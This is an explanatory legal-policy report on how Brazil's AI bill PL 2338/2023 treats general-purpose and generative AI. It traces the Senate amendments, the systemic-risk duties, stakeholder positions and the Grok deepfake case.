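# How Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 treats general-purpose and generative AI

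## How general-purpose AI entered the bill, and where the bill stands

PL 2338/2023 is a bill that would give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill"). Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and it reused much of a draft by a commission of jurists. The Senate passed a heavily rewritten version (the "Senate text") on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on 17 March 2025. Senado Federal's official chronology, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, gives both dates. The Chamber can still change any part of the text.

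The bill sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. The original text, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), banned a few uses as "excessive risk", including subliminal manipulation and social scoring by public bodies. It allowed a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis, subject to extra duties. The supplier determined a system's category through a preliminary assessment before release. The Senate text kept both categories but changed the lists of uses and the status of the assessment.

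A scheme like this depends on what a system is used for, and some AI has no particular use. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the member who redrafts a bill for a committee and recommends which amendments to accept. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), his report of 7 June 2024, defines the two kinds of system at issue. A general-purpose AI system is built on a model trained on large-scale data. It can do many distinct tasks, including ones nobody specifically designed it for, and can be integrated into other products. A generative AI system is meant specifically to produce or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. The two categories overlap. A chatbot like ChatGPT is both, while a tool that only makes pictures is generative but not general-purpose in any strong sense.

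"Foundation model" is the common term in the policy debate for the large trained model beneath such products. Gomes's June draft mentions "foundational systems" in passing but doesn't define them. The bill formally defines systems rather than models, even where an article goes on to mention models.

### From one sentence to a section of duties

The 2023 text already had a one-sentence rule on general-purpose AI. Article 13 required suppliers of such systems to include in their preliminary assessment the purposes or applications "indicated", with a reference to the high-risk list. On a natural reading, a company that offered its language model for screening job applicants would have to assess it as a hiring tool. A company that indicated no purpose would have had little to assess. The text had eight definitions, none for general-purpose or generative AI.

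Pacheco's text also included the phrase "systemic risks". Article 3 listed preventing and mitigating such risks among the general principles that everyone developing or using AI should observe. The text did not define the phrase or link it specifically to general-purpose systems.

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI to work through this bill and several competing ones, with Gomes as rapporteur. He released a preliminary text on 24 April 2024. The think tank ITS Rio finished its comments two weeks later, and its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) says the short deadline limited it to a few points. By 7 June at the latest, general-purpose AI had its own section, articles 32 to 34, which Gomes presented as an innovation meant to align the bill with the international context.

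Article 32 set seven requirements that a developer of a general-purpose model had to meet before release, ranging from risk testing with independent experts to lower energy use. They applied whether the developer sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence. Article 33 also required developers who provided access through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model, to cooperate with those companies in reducing risks. The exemption for private, non-commercial use did not apply to this section, and neither did the lighter regime that the draft called for on open standards and formats.

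Gomes also closed the gap in the 2023 sentence by requiring developers of general-purpose systems to assess the uses they could reasonably expect, not just the ones they had indicated.

The June section had no threshold. Article 34 let the regulator simplify the duties according to risk, but until it did so, a small open-source model had the same duties as the largest commercial one. Gomes removed the word "systemic" from the principle in article 3, which now covered "risks and harms" in general. He added it to article 15, among the criteria by which regulators could add new uses to the high-risk list. Article 15 gave cybersecurity, the soundness of elections and violence against vulnerable groups as examples, but its criteria did not determine which general-purpose developers had duties.

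Two more versions followed, on 18 June and 4 July. The July version still had the section on general-purpose AI; IAB, the Brazilian lawyers' institute, listed governance measures for "foundational" general-purpose and generative AI among that version's contents. The committee then postponed its vote, and little happened in public until the end of November, apart from a September hearing on self-regulation and a few late amendments.

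Gomes read out his next revision on 28 November 2024. He said the committee had by then sat for 470 days, analysed 149 amendments and received more than 2,000 pages of submissions, according to the minutes of that meeting (Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024)). He told the senators that the bill followed the principle of regulating the use of AI, not the technology itself. He also said that the preliminary assessment was no longer compulsory and that the law would instead encourage it as good practice.

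That principle does not fit easily with a section of the bill that imposes duties on a model before anyone has used it. The same revision seems to have narrowed that section. The evidence is a legal news service's running summary, DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2023). Its entry for 29 November 2024 lists, among the changes, the introduction of specific obligations for general-purpose AI based on "systemic risk". It reports that the bill defines this risk as potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI systems with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

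The word "introduction" is misleading if it suggests that developers had no obligations before. In June the bill applied them to every developer of a general-purpose model, and the threshold that limited them came later. The date of that change is fairly well supported but not certain. The 7 June draft has no threshold, and DataGuidance was describing changes since the committee's previous version. But that is one secondary summary, and the threshold could have been added in the draft of 18 June or 4 July. An entry of 5 December adds that preliminary assessments stayed mandatory for general-purpose and generative systems, so the switch to voluntary assessment did not help the developers of these models.

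### What the committee decided on 5 December 2024

Senators filed 49 more amendments between 28 November and 3 December. Seven of them directly concerned the duties on general-purpose AI. The committee met on 5 December to settle the text, and the minutes, Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), give Gomes's reasons for each decision.

Three of the amendments came from Senator Alessandro Vieira, who had filed them in June. Gomes accepted No. 14, which extended the obligations in article 30 (which replaced article 32 of the June draft) from general-purpose systems to generative ones. The main list of requirements in the June draft had covered only general-purpose models, while the provisions around it mentioned both kinds, so No. 14 also removed this inconsistency.

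He accepted Nos. 15 and 16 in part. As a result, the text spells out what "API" stands for and requires developers of systems with systemic risk to prepare technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use. The 7 June draft already contained substantially the same duty, for the benefit of developers further down the chain. Under the December wording, distributors (who supply a system) and deployers (who put it to use) should also be able to understand how the system works.

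Gomes described these three decisions as corrections to the record, covering amendments he had adopted without expressly saying so. The Senado Federal's chronology only partly fits that account. His votes from 18 June to 28 November list Nos. 15 and 16 as accepted in full but omit No. 14, leaving it among "the rest", which were rejected. By 3 December, No. 14 was listed as accepted and the other two as accepted only in part. According to this record, generative AI therefore came under article 30 between 28 November and 3 December. In Gomes's favour, the definition of systemic risk that DataGuidance reported on 29 November already covered generative systems, so the bill's wording may well have included them before the record showed that No. 14 had been accepted.

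The other four amendments would instead have limited the governance measures for general-purpose and generative AI: Nos. 163 and 164 (Mecias de Jesus), No. 184 (Izalci Lucas) and No. 198 (Laércio Oliveira). Gomes rejected all four as unnecessary, saying the text already makes clear that the measures apply to systems with systemic risk. He did not defend wider duties. His remark is also an official statement, from the person who wrote the text, that the systemic-risk threshold is supposed to govern this part of the bill.

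Two further decisions matter for companies that build on someone else's model:

- Nos. 175, 181 and 196 would have meant that a company takes on a new legal role only if it makes substantial or structural changes to a system, and not if it merely changes the purpose. Gomes rejected them, because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.
- No. 149 asked for rules on "interactive AI". Gomes thought the subject too complex and fast-moving to settle then. He added an updating clause instead, article 78, under which the SIA (the network of regulators that the bill creates) will periodically study whether the law needs revision.

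The sharper political fight was over information integrity, roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people read and see. Article 31 of the 28 November version tied generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. Gomes deleted it when he partly accepted amendment No. 153, by Senator Marcos Rogério. Based on the same amendment, he removed risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for new high-risk uses. Based on Nos. 153, 165 and 183, he also took the AI systems of internet applications off the high-risk list. His stated reason was that free expression is a basic premise of any democratic society and that the bill could never serve to restrict it. No. 157 added article 77, a safeguard against reading the law in ways that limit expression.

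He did, however, reject No. 154, which had a similar theme, and keep the closing words of article 42, which is about reporting serious incidents. In the June draft, the corresponding words covered serious violations of information integrity and of the democratic process, so a little of the idea probably remains there.

Senator Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, backed the report as a whole but objected to the deletion. In the minutes of the Senado Federal, he calls the dispute artificial because, in his view, nobody was discussing fake news or who spreads it. He said the bill was about those who build AI, gather the information and make a product out of it. He gave the example of a user who asks an AI system for an article and gets one with unreliable content. Costa argued that the producer is at fault in such a case, and that whoever asked and paid should at least be guaranteed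 sound and truthful information.

Gomes's stated reason doesn't really address this, because a duty of care on the developer of a text generator is different from a rule about what citizens may post. Costa's version also has a problem, because a legal guarantee of truthful output requires someone to decide what is true, and he did not say who.

Another government ally, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues, said he wanted to reopen Nos. 153 and 157 on the Senate floor. But on 10 December the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes, so the full Senate never voted on the old article 31 by itself. The Senate adopted the committee's version with one change of wording, in article 44, and four senators recorded their opposition. The same vote shelved PL 21/2020, a ten-article AI bill of general principles that the Chamber had passed earlier.

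### In the Chamber of Deputies

The bill goes back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. Gomes expected this, and told his colleagues in December 2024 that their vote was only a first step.

The Chamber's rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy for the Progressistas party (PP) from the state of Paraíba. At a forum in Lisbon in early June 2026, he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). A few days later, on 9 June, the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that he did so because the Chamber's text was still in preparation and progress depended on talks with the Senate first. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) identified the unfinished text as Ribeiro's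 report.

Discussion continued over the following months, but no vote was reported. On 3 August, Congress's Social Communication Council, an advisory body, debated the bill. One question was whether journalists and other content producers should be paid for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). In late August, during the election campaign, Ribeiro was still rapporteur and still counted the bill among his priorities, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

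News searches covering November and early December 2026 found no published Chamber draft of the AI bill and no report of a vote on it. A draft may exist without having drawn coverage, but the Senate text is the latest available version of the bill's rules on general-purpose AI. *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, published by the Câmara dos Deputados' news agency on 3 December, reported that deputies had passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets. Motta stressed that this bill expressly forbids interference with content moderation or free expression. Concern about such interference had led to the removal of article 31 from the AI bill two years earlier.

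## What the Senate text requires of developers

The duties are easiest to follow in the full draft (the "December draft") in *Complementação de voto*, which Gomes gave the committee on 3 December 2024, a week before the Senate vote. The Senate text may differ from this draft in places. The committee deleted article 31 on 5 December, among other changes, and the full Senate reworded article 44. According to the official chronology of Pacheco's bill, Senate staff also attached a revised text on 19 December.

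The differences between the December draft and the Senate text that matter for general-purpose AI are probably small. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber's committee, quotes the bill's definition of systemic risk as it then stood, in wording identical to the December draft. A September 2025 presentation on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados quotes article 19 with slightly different word order and numbers articles 34 and 44 as the draft does. Articles 32 and 33, which came just after the deleted article, are the most likely to have new numbers in the Senate text.

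### Definitions

Article 4 keeps the core of the June draft's definition of general-purpose AI, a system based on a model trained on large-scale data, and doesn't specify how large the data must be. The bill usually defines systems, but the December draft defines generative AI as a *model*. The later articles refer to "systems" again.

A developer is anyone who develops or commissions an AI system in order to market it or use it in a service under their own name or brand, whether or not they charge for it. Research and testing before release are exempt from the bill but must still comply with consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt from the bill.

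The main duties fall on developers of "general-purpose and generative" systems. This probably means systems of either kind, because Gomes explained that he accepted amendment No. 14 to bring in generative systems as well as general-purpose ones. Read strictly, though, the phrase covers only systems that are both, so a tool that only makes pictures might be exempt. The first requirement in article 30 also still mentions only a "general-purpose" model.

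The Senate text defines systemic risk in terms of a significant impact on "individual and social" fundamental rights. Social rights in Brazil's constitution include health, education and work, so the definition covers much more than disasters.

Neither the definition nor the section on general-purpose AI (articles 29 to 33) contains a threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training or a number of users. They contain no criteria for deciding which effects are significant, and no procedure by which a regulator would designate a system. Some neighbouring provisions come close:

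- Article 12 lets the competent authority, the ANPD, reclassify an AI system after giving notice and hearing the company. It is about a system's degree of risk in general, and it is unclear whether that includes systemic risk.
- Article 15 still has "systemic" harm among its criteria, but regulators use these to add new high-risk *uses*, not to pick out models.
- Article 46 lets the ANPD issue general rules on AI, which could fill the gap. The topics it lists for binding rules are public information about AI use, impact assessments and incident reports.

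The current definition could be read broadly or narrowly. It covers "potential" effects, and almost any popular chatbot could discriminate against someone or expose personal data. But a developer could argue that its model has no significant impact by itself, because the harm depends on what customers do with it. Under the December draft, the developer is the first to decide which reading applies.

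### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment optional for AI in general. A company that does one can benefit when regulators set penalties and can get priority in conformity assessment (an accredited body's check for compliance with the rules).

Article 29 makes the assessment compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative AI. They must identify the system's expected levels of risk, including potential systemic risk, and take account of the uses they can reasonably expect. They must also document how they developed the system. The two articles are compatible because article 29 is a special rule for one kind of AI.

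The preliminary assessment is a fairly light duty. Article 4 defines it as a simplified self-assessment, and article 29 does not require the developer to hire an outside assessor or file the result. However, article 12 allows a sectoral authority (the regulator for a particular industry) to demand access to an assessment or require a company to carry one out.

The text has some inconsistencies. Article 29 refers to criteria in "Section I" of its own chapter, which it labels "High Risk", but that section contains general provisions. The high-risk criteria are in the previous chapter. Article 12 has sectoral authorities decide when companies can skip an assessment that is already optional. The September 2025 presentation on the Câmara dos Deputados website also points out this conflict.

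More importantly, Gomes's reason for rejecting the four amendments that would have limited the general-purpose duties to high-risk systems doesn't fit article 29. He pointed to the systemic-risk threshold, which applies to article 30. It couldn't apply to article 29, because developers use the assessment required by that article to find out whether there is systemic risk. Article 32, on cooperation with other companies, has no such threshold either.

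Every developer of general-purpose or generative AI has at least some duties that makers of ordinary low-risk software don't have. CGI.br's *Nota Tecnica PL 2338 Regulacao IA*, a technical note by Brazil's internet steering committee, similarly describes AI that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose as having few and simpler obligations.

Article 25 requires an *algorithmic impact assessment* when an AI system or its use is high-risk. The assessment covers the system's effects on fundamental rights and ways to reduce the harm, and its conclusions are public except for trade secrets. The duty falls on the developer or deployer, depending on their role. The ANPD can also order an assessment under article 12 if it gives reasons. A developer of a general-purpose model could therefore have to do one under article 25 or 12, but not under articles 29 or 30, or merely because the model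 is general-purpose.

### Extra duties for systems with systemic risk

If a general-purpose or generative system has systemic risk, article 30 sets seven requirements that its developer must meet before releasing it commercially:

1. Describe the general-purpose AI model.
2. Document the tests and analyses done to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible".
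3. Document the risks that remain after development and that the developer cannot mitigate.
4. Use only datasets collected and processed lawfully, with adequate data governance, especially for personal data.
5. Publish a summary of the training data, in a form that regulation will specify.
6. Design the system to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, following the applicable standards, and to improve efficiency.
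7. Prepare technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that other developers, distributors and deployers understand how the system works.

Most of these requirements are paperwork, but the records would help a regulator investigating a harmful model find out what the developer tested and which risks it knew about. Article 30 doesn't specify any tests, and it no longer mentions the independent experts of the June draft. It also sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. A developer that finds a serious risk it can't fix must document it, but could then release the model without breaching this article. The training-data summary is the only item on the list that the developer must publish.

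The fourth requirement mostly repeats existing law, since companies already have to process personal data lawfully. In practice, it means a developer who breaks data protection law while training a model with systemic risk would also break the AI law.

Deleting article 31 removed more than the argument about free expression might suggest. The article required every developer that commercially released a generative AI system, with or without systemic risk, to identify, analyse *and mitigate* reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity and free expression, and to give regulators evidence of this on request. Without it, the section on general-purpose AI does not expressly require developers to mitigate risks from generative systems below the systemic-risk threshold.

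Like the June version, article 30 applies however the developer distributes a model, including under a free and open-source licence, but only if the release is "for commercial purposes". A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers is therefore probably covered, while a university that publishes one for research probably isn't. The draft does not settle the cases in between, such as a non-profit whose free model companies then sell.

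Under article 33, the ANPD and the other members of the SIA decide when to simplify or waive the general-purpose duties, based on risk and the state of the technology. Under article 1, the SIA must create simpler regimes for open standards and formats (unless high-risk), for innovation and research in industry, and for projects of public interest or industrial priority. It is unclear whether an open-source model counts as an "open format". Developers can write or join codes of good practice to show that they comply with article 30, and the ANPD approves codes for general-purpose AI.

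### Helping companies that build on a model

Many companies use general-purpose AI through an API and know little about how the developer trained or tested it. Article 32 requires developers who offer their systems this way to cooperate with those companies for as long as the developers provide and support the service. This is meant to allow adequate risk mitigation and respect for the rights in the bill.

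The committee limited this cooperation to the "measure of their participation", so a model developer is not responsible for everything a customer builds. Article 32 does not list what the developer must hand over. Article 18 is more specific about high-risk systems and requires companies in the chain to give each other the necessary information, along with the technical access and help that can reasonably be expected, while protecting trade secrets.

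Under article 18, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose counts as a developer for the purposes of the whole law. The draft contains no provision releasing the original developer from its own duties when this happens.

### Banned uses, labels and copyright

Article 13 bans AI for purposes such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to cause harm, predicting crime from someone's personality, and producing child sexual abuse material. It also bans autonomous weapons, illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public spaces. These bans mostly depend on a system's purpose, and making abuse material is not the purpose of a general-purpose image generator, even if some users use it for that. For such systems, the important part is a separate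 sentence requiring all AI developers to take measures to curb the banned uses, though it does not specify which measures are enough or how well they have to work.

Article 19 requires an identifier in synthetic content, so that people can check whether the content is authentic, where it came from or how someone has changed it. The details depend on regulation, the context and the state of the technology. Artistic, cultural and entertainment works can carry a more discreet label, such as one in the credits or metadata, if this doesn't risk spreading false information. The ANPD is supposed to offer a library of labelling software.

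The scope of article 19 is open to dispute on at least two points:

- It is in the section of the bill headed "high-risk systems", but its wording covers any AI system that generates synthetic content. The broader reading makes more sense, because an exception for films and artworks would have little to do in a rule limited to uses like hiring and border control.
- It does not clearly identify who must add the label. Grammatically, the duty falls on "the AI system". A developer can build watermarking into an image model, but a deployer may be the only one who knows how the public will see the image.

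The duty also covers text, which the bill includes in its definition of synthetic content. Text is harder to label than images because people can copy and retype it, so how the duty applies in practice may depend largely on what regulators consider feasible.

The bill would give creators the right to know about the use of their works in training and to be paid for it, according to Vilela, a journalist writing for the Brasília news site BSB Capital. These rights are separate from the training-data summary in article 30, which applies only to systems with systemic risk. In its last round of changes, the committee accepted one copyright amendment in full and several in part. Gomes said he aimed to balance the affected sectors without unduly restricting authors' rights. Payment was still contentious in August 2026.

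### Regulators and penalties

The ANPD coordinates the SIA, and sectoral authorities regulate AI in their own industries. Article 47 gives the ANPD full power to make rules, inspect and punish in activities that have no sectoral regulator. Developing a general-purpose model isn't obviously part of any regulated industry, so the ANPD would probably supervise most model developers, while a bank or hospital using the same model would answer to its usual regulator.

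Companies must report serious security incidents, but only once the sectoral authority has set the deadline and defined what counts as serious. Under article 25, they must also immediately tell the authority and the other companies in the chain about significant, unexpected risks to people's rights discovered after release.

Article 50 sets out the penalties, including a maximum fine usually quoted as R$50 million or 2% of revenue. When deciding on a penalty, regulators can treat following a voluntary code or setting up governance measures as a sign of good faith.

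Developers could also face claims for damages under the consumer code or the civil code. Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the AI works makes the case excessively hard to prove.

### An example: a chatbot model in a bank

The December draft would very likely apply to a foreign developer that sells a chatbot model through an API to a Brazilian bank, which uses it to help decide who gets a loan. The draft covers AI "in Brazil", its opening article has no exemption for foreign companies, and the developer would be putting the system on the Brazilian market.

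A lot depends on whether the loan decisions are a high-risk use. Pacheco's original bill listed credit rating as high-risk (AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an unofficial English translation). The December draft does not, but it still lists decisions on access to "essential" private and public services, which arguably include loans. However, the original bill listed essential services and credit rating separately, which suggests that essential services did not include credit rating. Lending is therefore probably not high-risk unless a regulator adds it, which could well happen because Gomes described the list as open and illustrative.

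| Situation | Foreign developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Lending is not high-risk and the model has no systemic risk | Must do a preliminary assessment that considers expected uses, take measures against banned uses and cooperate with the bank | Must tell customers when they are dealing with AI and respect their privacy and right not to suffer unlawful discrimination; preliminary assessment is optional |
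| Lending is high-risk | Probably also has to keep governance records, test safety, address bias and supply information to the bank | Must also check accuracy and discrimination, document testing and human oversight, and give customers an explanation, a way to contest the decision and human review |
| The model has systemic risk | Must also meet the seven requirements of article 30 before commercial release | Has no extra duties from this alone, but should get technical documentation and clear instructions |

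The middle row is marked "probably" because article 18 places these duties on developers of high-risk systems but leaves it unclear whether a model becomes a high-risk system for its developer because one customer uses it for lending. The developer has a stronger argument that it doesn't if it never marketed the model for credit and the bank didn't tell it about the plan. Article 18 also limits each company's measures to its own stage of the system's life and what it knows about the use. Someone would still have to do the algorithmic impact assessment, and the bank is the more natural choice because it knows its customers and how much weight its staff give to the model's answers.

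The bank might also count as a developer. Retraining the model on the bank's loan records looks like a substantial modification. It is less clear whether just connecting the API to a loan system counts as one, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to change. If the bank is a developer, it has a developer's duties for its lending tool as well as a deployer's.

Systemic risk and high risk are independent in this example. The model could pose a systemic risk because of its effects across the country even if the bank used it only to answer questions about opening hours. The developer would then have to meet the article 30 duties, and the bank would have very few duties. A small model used only for lending could fall under the high-risk rules without coming under article 30.

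## Whether Brazil should regulate foundation models

Few of the organisations that took sides on PL 2338/2023 have said much about foundation models. They argued mostly about the high-risk list, facial recognition, copyright and the preliminary assessment, so their views on foundation models often have to be inferred. Roughly, some want binding duties on developers, some want rules only on how models are used, and some would accept a narrower law that still covers general-purpose models.

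### Binding duties on developers

The most detailed case for regulation comes from Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), researchers at the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil. In *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*, they note that foundation models are hard to fit into a law organised by use, because they have many uses and some can't be foreseen. They therefore propose a precautionary rule, under which developers should address the risks they can reasonably expect as well as the known ones, and should not treat uncertainty as a reason for inaction. They think the risks these models already pose, such as disinformation, discrimination and weaker competition, are enough to justify compulsory assessment and mitigation.

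Bioni and colleagues also discuss an objection that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker raised to a draft of the EU AI Act. Hacker argued that requiring a risk assessment with independent experts for every large generative model would in effect treat them all as high-risk and make them unviable. Bioni and colleagues concede that assessment could be onerous and that some details might have to change, but they still want it. The Senate text partly addresses Hacker's objection, because it does not require independent experts and limits the longest list of duties to systems with systemic risk.

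Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed the bill's 28 November 2024 version and opposed industry attempts to exempt development and prototyping from impact assessment. The group's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes no change to the definition of systemic risk, which is a little surprising given how vague that definition is. It asks instead for a right to object to the use of one's personal data in training and a right not to be manipulated by AI in ways that harm one's autonomy. The group expects the second right to make developers limit how far chatbots imitate people.

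Coalizão Direitos na Rede is a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, including Data Privacy Brasil, so the two groups' views are not independent. The coalition argued in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that responsibility should begin with a system's conception and design. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), it asked for a compulsory preliminary assessment for everyone who develops, supplies or deploys AI. CGI.br, whose members come from several sectors, wants the same and calls it contradictory for a risk-based law to make risk analysis optional.

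The consumer group Idec complained in December 2024 that the final Senate version "drastically reduces" safeguards, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. Idec objected to dropping the compulsory assessment and to letting companies assess themselves.

A compulsory assessment would change little for foundation models, because article 29 already requires their developers to do one. It would mainly affect companies that build on the models or deploy them. But Idec's complaint about self-assessment applies to foundation models, because under the Senate text the developer is the first to judge whether its own model poses systemic risk.

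### Regulating uses and leaving the technology alone

The opposing view is that whether a model is safe or dangerous depends on how it is used, so the law should regulate uses such as loan decisions and diagnoses. IAB took this position on the July 2024 draft. It called for general principles governing the use of the technology and warned that detailed rules could quickly become obsolete.

The fullest statement is Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial's *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta o cenário internacional* (2023), an open letter from November of that year. Its signatories include the software association ABES and several other technology trade bodies. They wanted sectoral regulators to write the rules under shared principles, without the bill's fixed risk categories. They cited ANAC, the civil aviation agency, which issued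 4,098 regulatory acts between 2006 and 2023 and presumably knows more about AI in aircraft than a central AI regulator would. They also noted that the jurists delivered their draft in December 2022, only a month after generative AI reached the Brazilian public, and asked senators to wait for international standards.

Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, offered an alternative text in 2023 that belongs with this approach.

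The aviation example is persuasive for aviation but less helpful for a general chatbot, which people use for homework, legal questions and medical advice, and which no sectoral regulator clearly oversees. The letter also predates the section on general-purpose AI, so it doesn't show how the signatories would judge article 30.

Some may also favor technology-neutral law but still want models regulated. In its comments of May 2024, ANPD (2024) advised against defining "foundation models" or "generative AI", because new kinds of model could make the definitions useless, but it wanted the law to focus on preventing systemic risks. The Senate text follows this advice only in part, since it defines generative AI.

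### A narrower law that covers general-purpose models

In December 2024, ABES complained that the bill still focused on "regulating the technology, not the use made of it", BNamericas reported. In the same statement, ABES said Brazilian industry wanted a law that applied only to high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. The two positions look contradictory, because a general-purpose model is a technology, not a use.

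The two views are compatible if the complaint is mainly about ordinary software. A law organised by use can leave a low-risk scheduling tool unregulated, but it can't do that with a general-purpose model, which therefore needs its own category. A separate category would also suit many software companies, which build products on other people's models and would presumably prefer the duties to fall on whoever trained them, though ABES has not said so. The proposal may also have been a fallback position, offered just before a vote that industry expected to lose.

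ABES would let the law cover general-purpose models but opposes some of the obligations it would place on their developers. In an open letter with 13 other associations, it warned that the bill could make AI training unfeasible in Brazil, citing payment for content and the disclosure of training datasets. A separate business statement, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), also addressed copyright.

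The narrower law might not differ much from the Senate text. CGI.br says the few obligations the bill places on ordinary low-risk AI largely repeat rights in existing laws. If that is right, removing such AI from the bill would do little to reduce companies' obligations, and the main disagreement is over how much the law should require of the developers it still covers.

Other business groups are harder to place:

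- Febraban, the banking federation, supported the final version and called it "adequate and viable", according to BNamericas. Banks mostly deploy models, and the bill would entitle them to more information from developers.
- CNI, the national industry confederation, resisted the bill before the December 2024 committee vote, as did Google and Meta, Brasil de Fato reported. In another article, Brasil de Fato partly blamed lobbying by CNI and technology companies for an earlier failure to hold the vote. Opposing the bill is different from opposing duties on foundation models, though, and CNI's view on the latter is unclear.
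- FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais, praised the bill's emphasis on human oversight. In the same study, FIEMG (2025) highlighted its principles of accountability and full compensation for harm from systemic risks. These are comments on general principles, so they don't put FIEMG clearly in any camp.

### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on the social network X. By early January 2026 people were using one of its features to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. CGI.br says this happened on a large scale and cites a Brazilian woman whose photo Grok edited to show her in a bikini. On 12 January Idec asked the federal government to suspend Grok, saying it violated the rights of children, adolescents and women.

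The authorities had no AI law to use. Later that month the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat reportedly responded by jointly recommending that X stop Grok from producing such images, a milder measure than the suspension Idec wanted.

The Senate text bans AI "with the purpose of" enabling child sexual abuse material, and CGI.br argues that this wording would not cover Grok. xAI advertised an assistant with "unfiltered answers", but it didn't design Grok to make abusive images. In August 2025, before the scandal, Coalizão Direitos na Rede had already warned that the wording allows tools that generate abuse material as long as nobody created them for that purpose, and that this weakens the incentive to build in safeguards.

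The coalition proposes deleting the purpose condition and banning systems that "enable" the production of such material. Read literally, that wording could ban almost any capable image generator, because determined users can sometimes get around good safeguards. CGI.br would keep the condition but add a consequence to the existing duty to curb banned uses. An authority could classify a system as excessive risk, and so ban it, if it proved in formal proceedings that the developer had repeatedly failed to take measures. This is more workable but slow, and many people could be victims before anyone proved a repeated failure.

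A second gap is that this part of the ban protects only children and adolescents. CGI.br cites a study that found more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) were women, and therefore proposes an additional ban covering sexual images of anyone who hasn't expressly consented. But the proposed ban uses the same words, "with the purpose of", so it wouldn't cover a general-purpose system like Grok either unless the authority used the reclassification procedure.

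CGI.br is right about the ban, but regulators could still act under the Senate text. Developers would already have to take measures to curb banned uses, and a regulator could punish a company that took none. This duty wouldn't help with sexual images of adults, which are not on the list of banned uses. The duty to mitigate risks in the deleted article 31 probably would have helped.

### Who can best prevent harm

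Supporters of developer duties argue that only the developer knows what went into the model and can change how it behaves for everyone. Bioni and colleagues cite the European Parliament's reasoning that companies further down the chain lack control over a model's development, so the original provider should have heavier duties. A Brazilian start-up that uses a model through an API can filter its answers but can't inspect its training data.

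One argument against regulating foundation models is that developers don't know the context in which their models will be used. A hospital, for example, knows which patients a tool will assess and whether a doctor checks the result. A developer that tried to prevent every harmful use in advance might also block many legitimate ones.

The Grok case is limited evidence on whether Brazil should regulate foundation models. Musk's companies both built the model and offered it to the public, so the case can't show which company should act when one builds a model and another offers it. It does show that ordinary people with a photo and a prompt can cause serious harm without any bank, hospital or other business choosing a high-risk use. Rules that apply only to businesses' high-risk uses would have done little to address that harm.

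The two kinds of duty can also be combined. Bioni and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others to audit the developer's organisation, then the model before anyone builds it into a product, and then each application. Comparing products built on the same model would give better evidence on how to divide the duties. Rules for developers would do more if most of the products showed the same harmful behaviour despite the deployers' precautions, while rules on use would do more if the behaviour appeared only where deployers were careless.

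### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new duties can point to many existing laws, including the consumer code, the civil code, the data protection law (LGPD), the internet law known as the Marco Civil, and sectoral rules on products such as medical software. Data Privacy Brasil accepts part of this argument, noting that the consumer code's criminal provisions on misleading advertising apply when a company uses AI to mislead.

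The ANPD's action against Meta in 2024 is the best earlier example. Meta had changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on Brazilian users' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop or be fined R$50,000 a day. The agency's concerns included Meta's legal justification, the difficulty of opting out and the use of children's data. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make opting out easier and exclude under-18s' data for the time being.

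Existing law let a Brazilian regulator interrupt the training of a foreign company's models within days of the policy taking effect, which makes it stronger than critics sometimes imply. But the ANPD could act because Meta was using personal data. The LGPD would have given it much less legal basis to act on concerns about what the finished model could do, and the law doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous behaviour before release.

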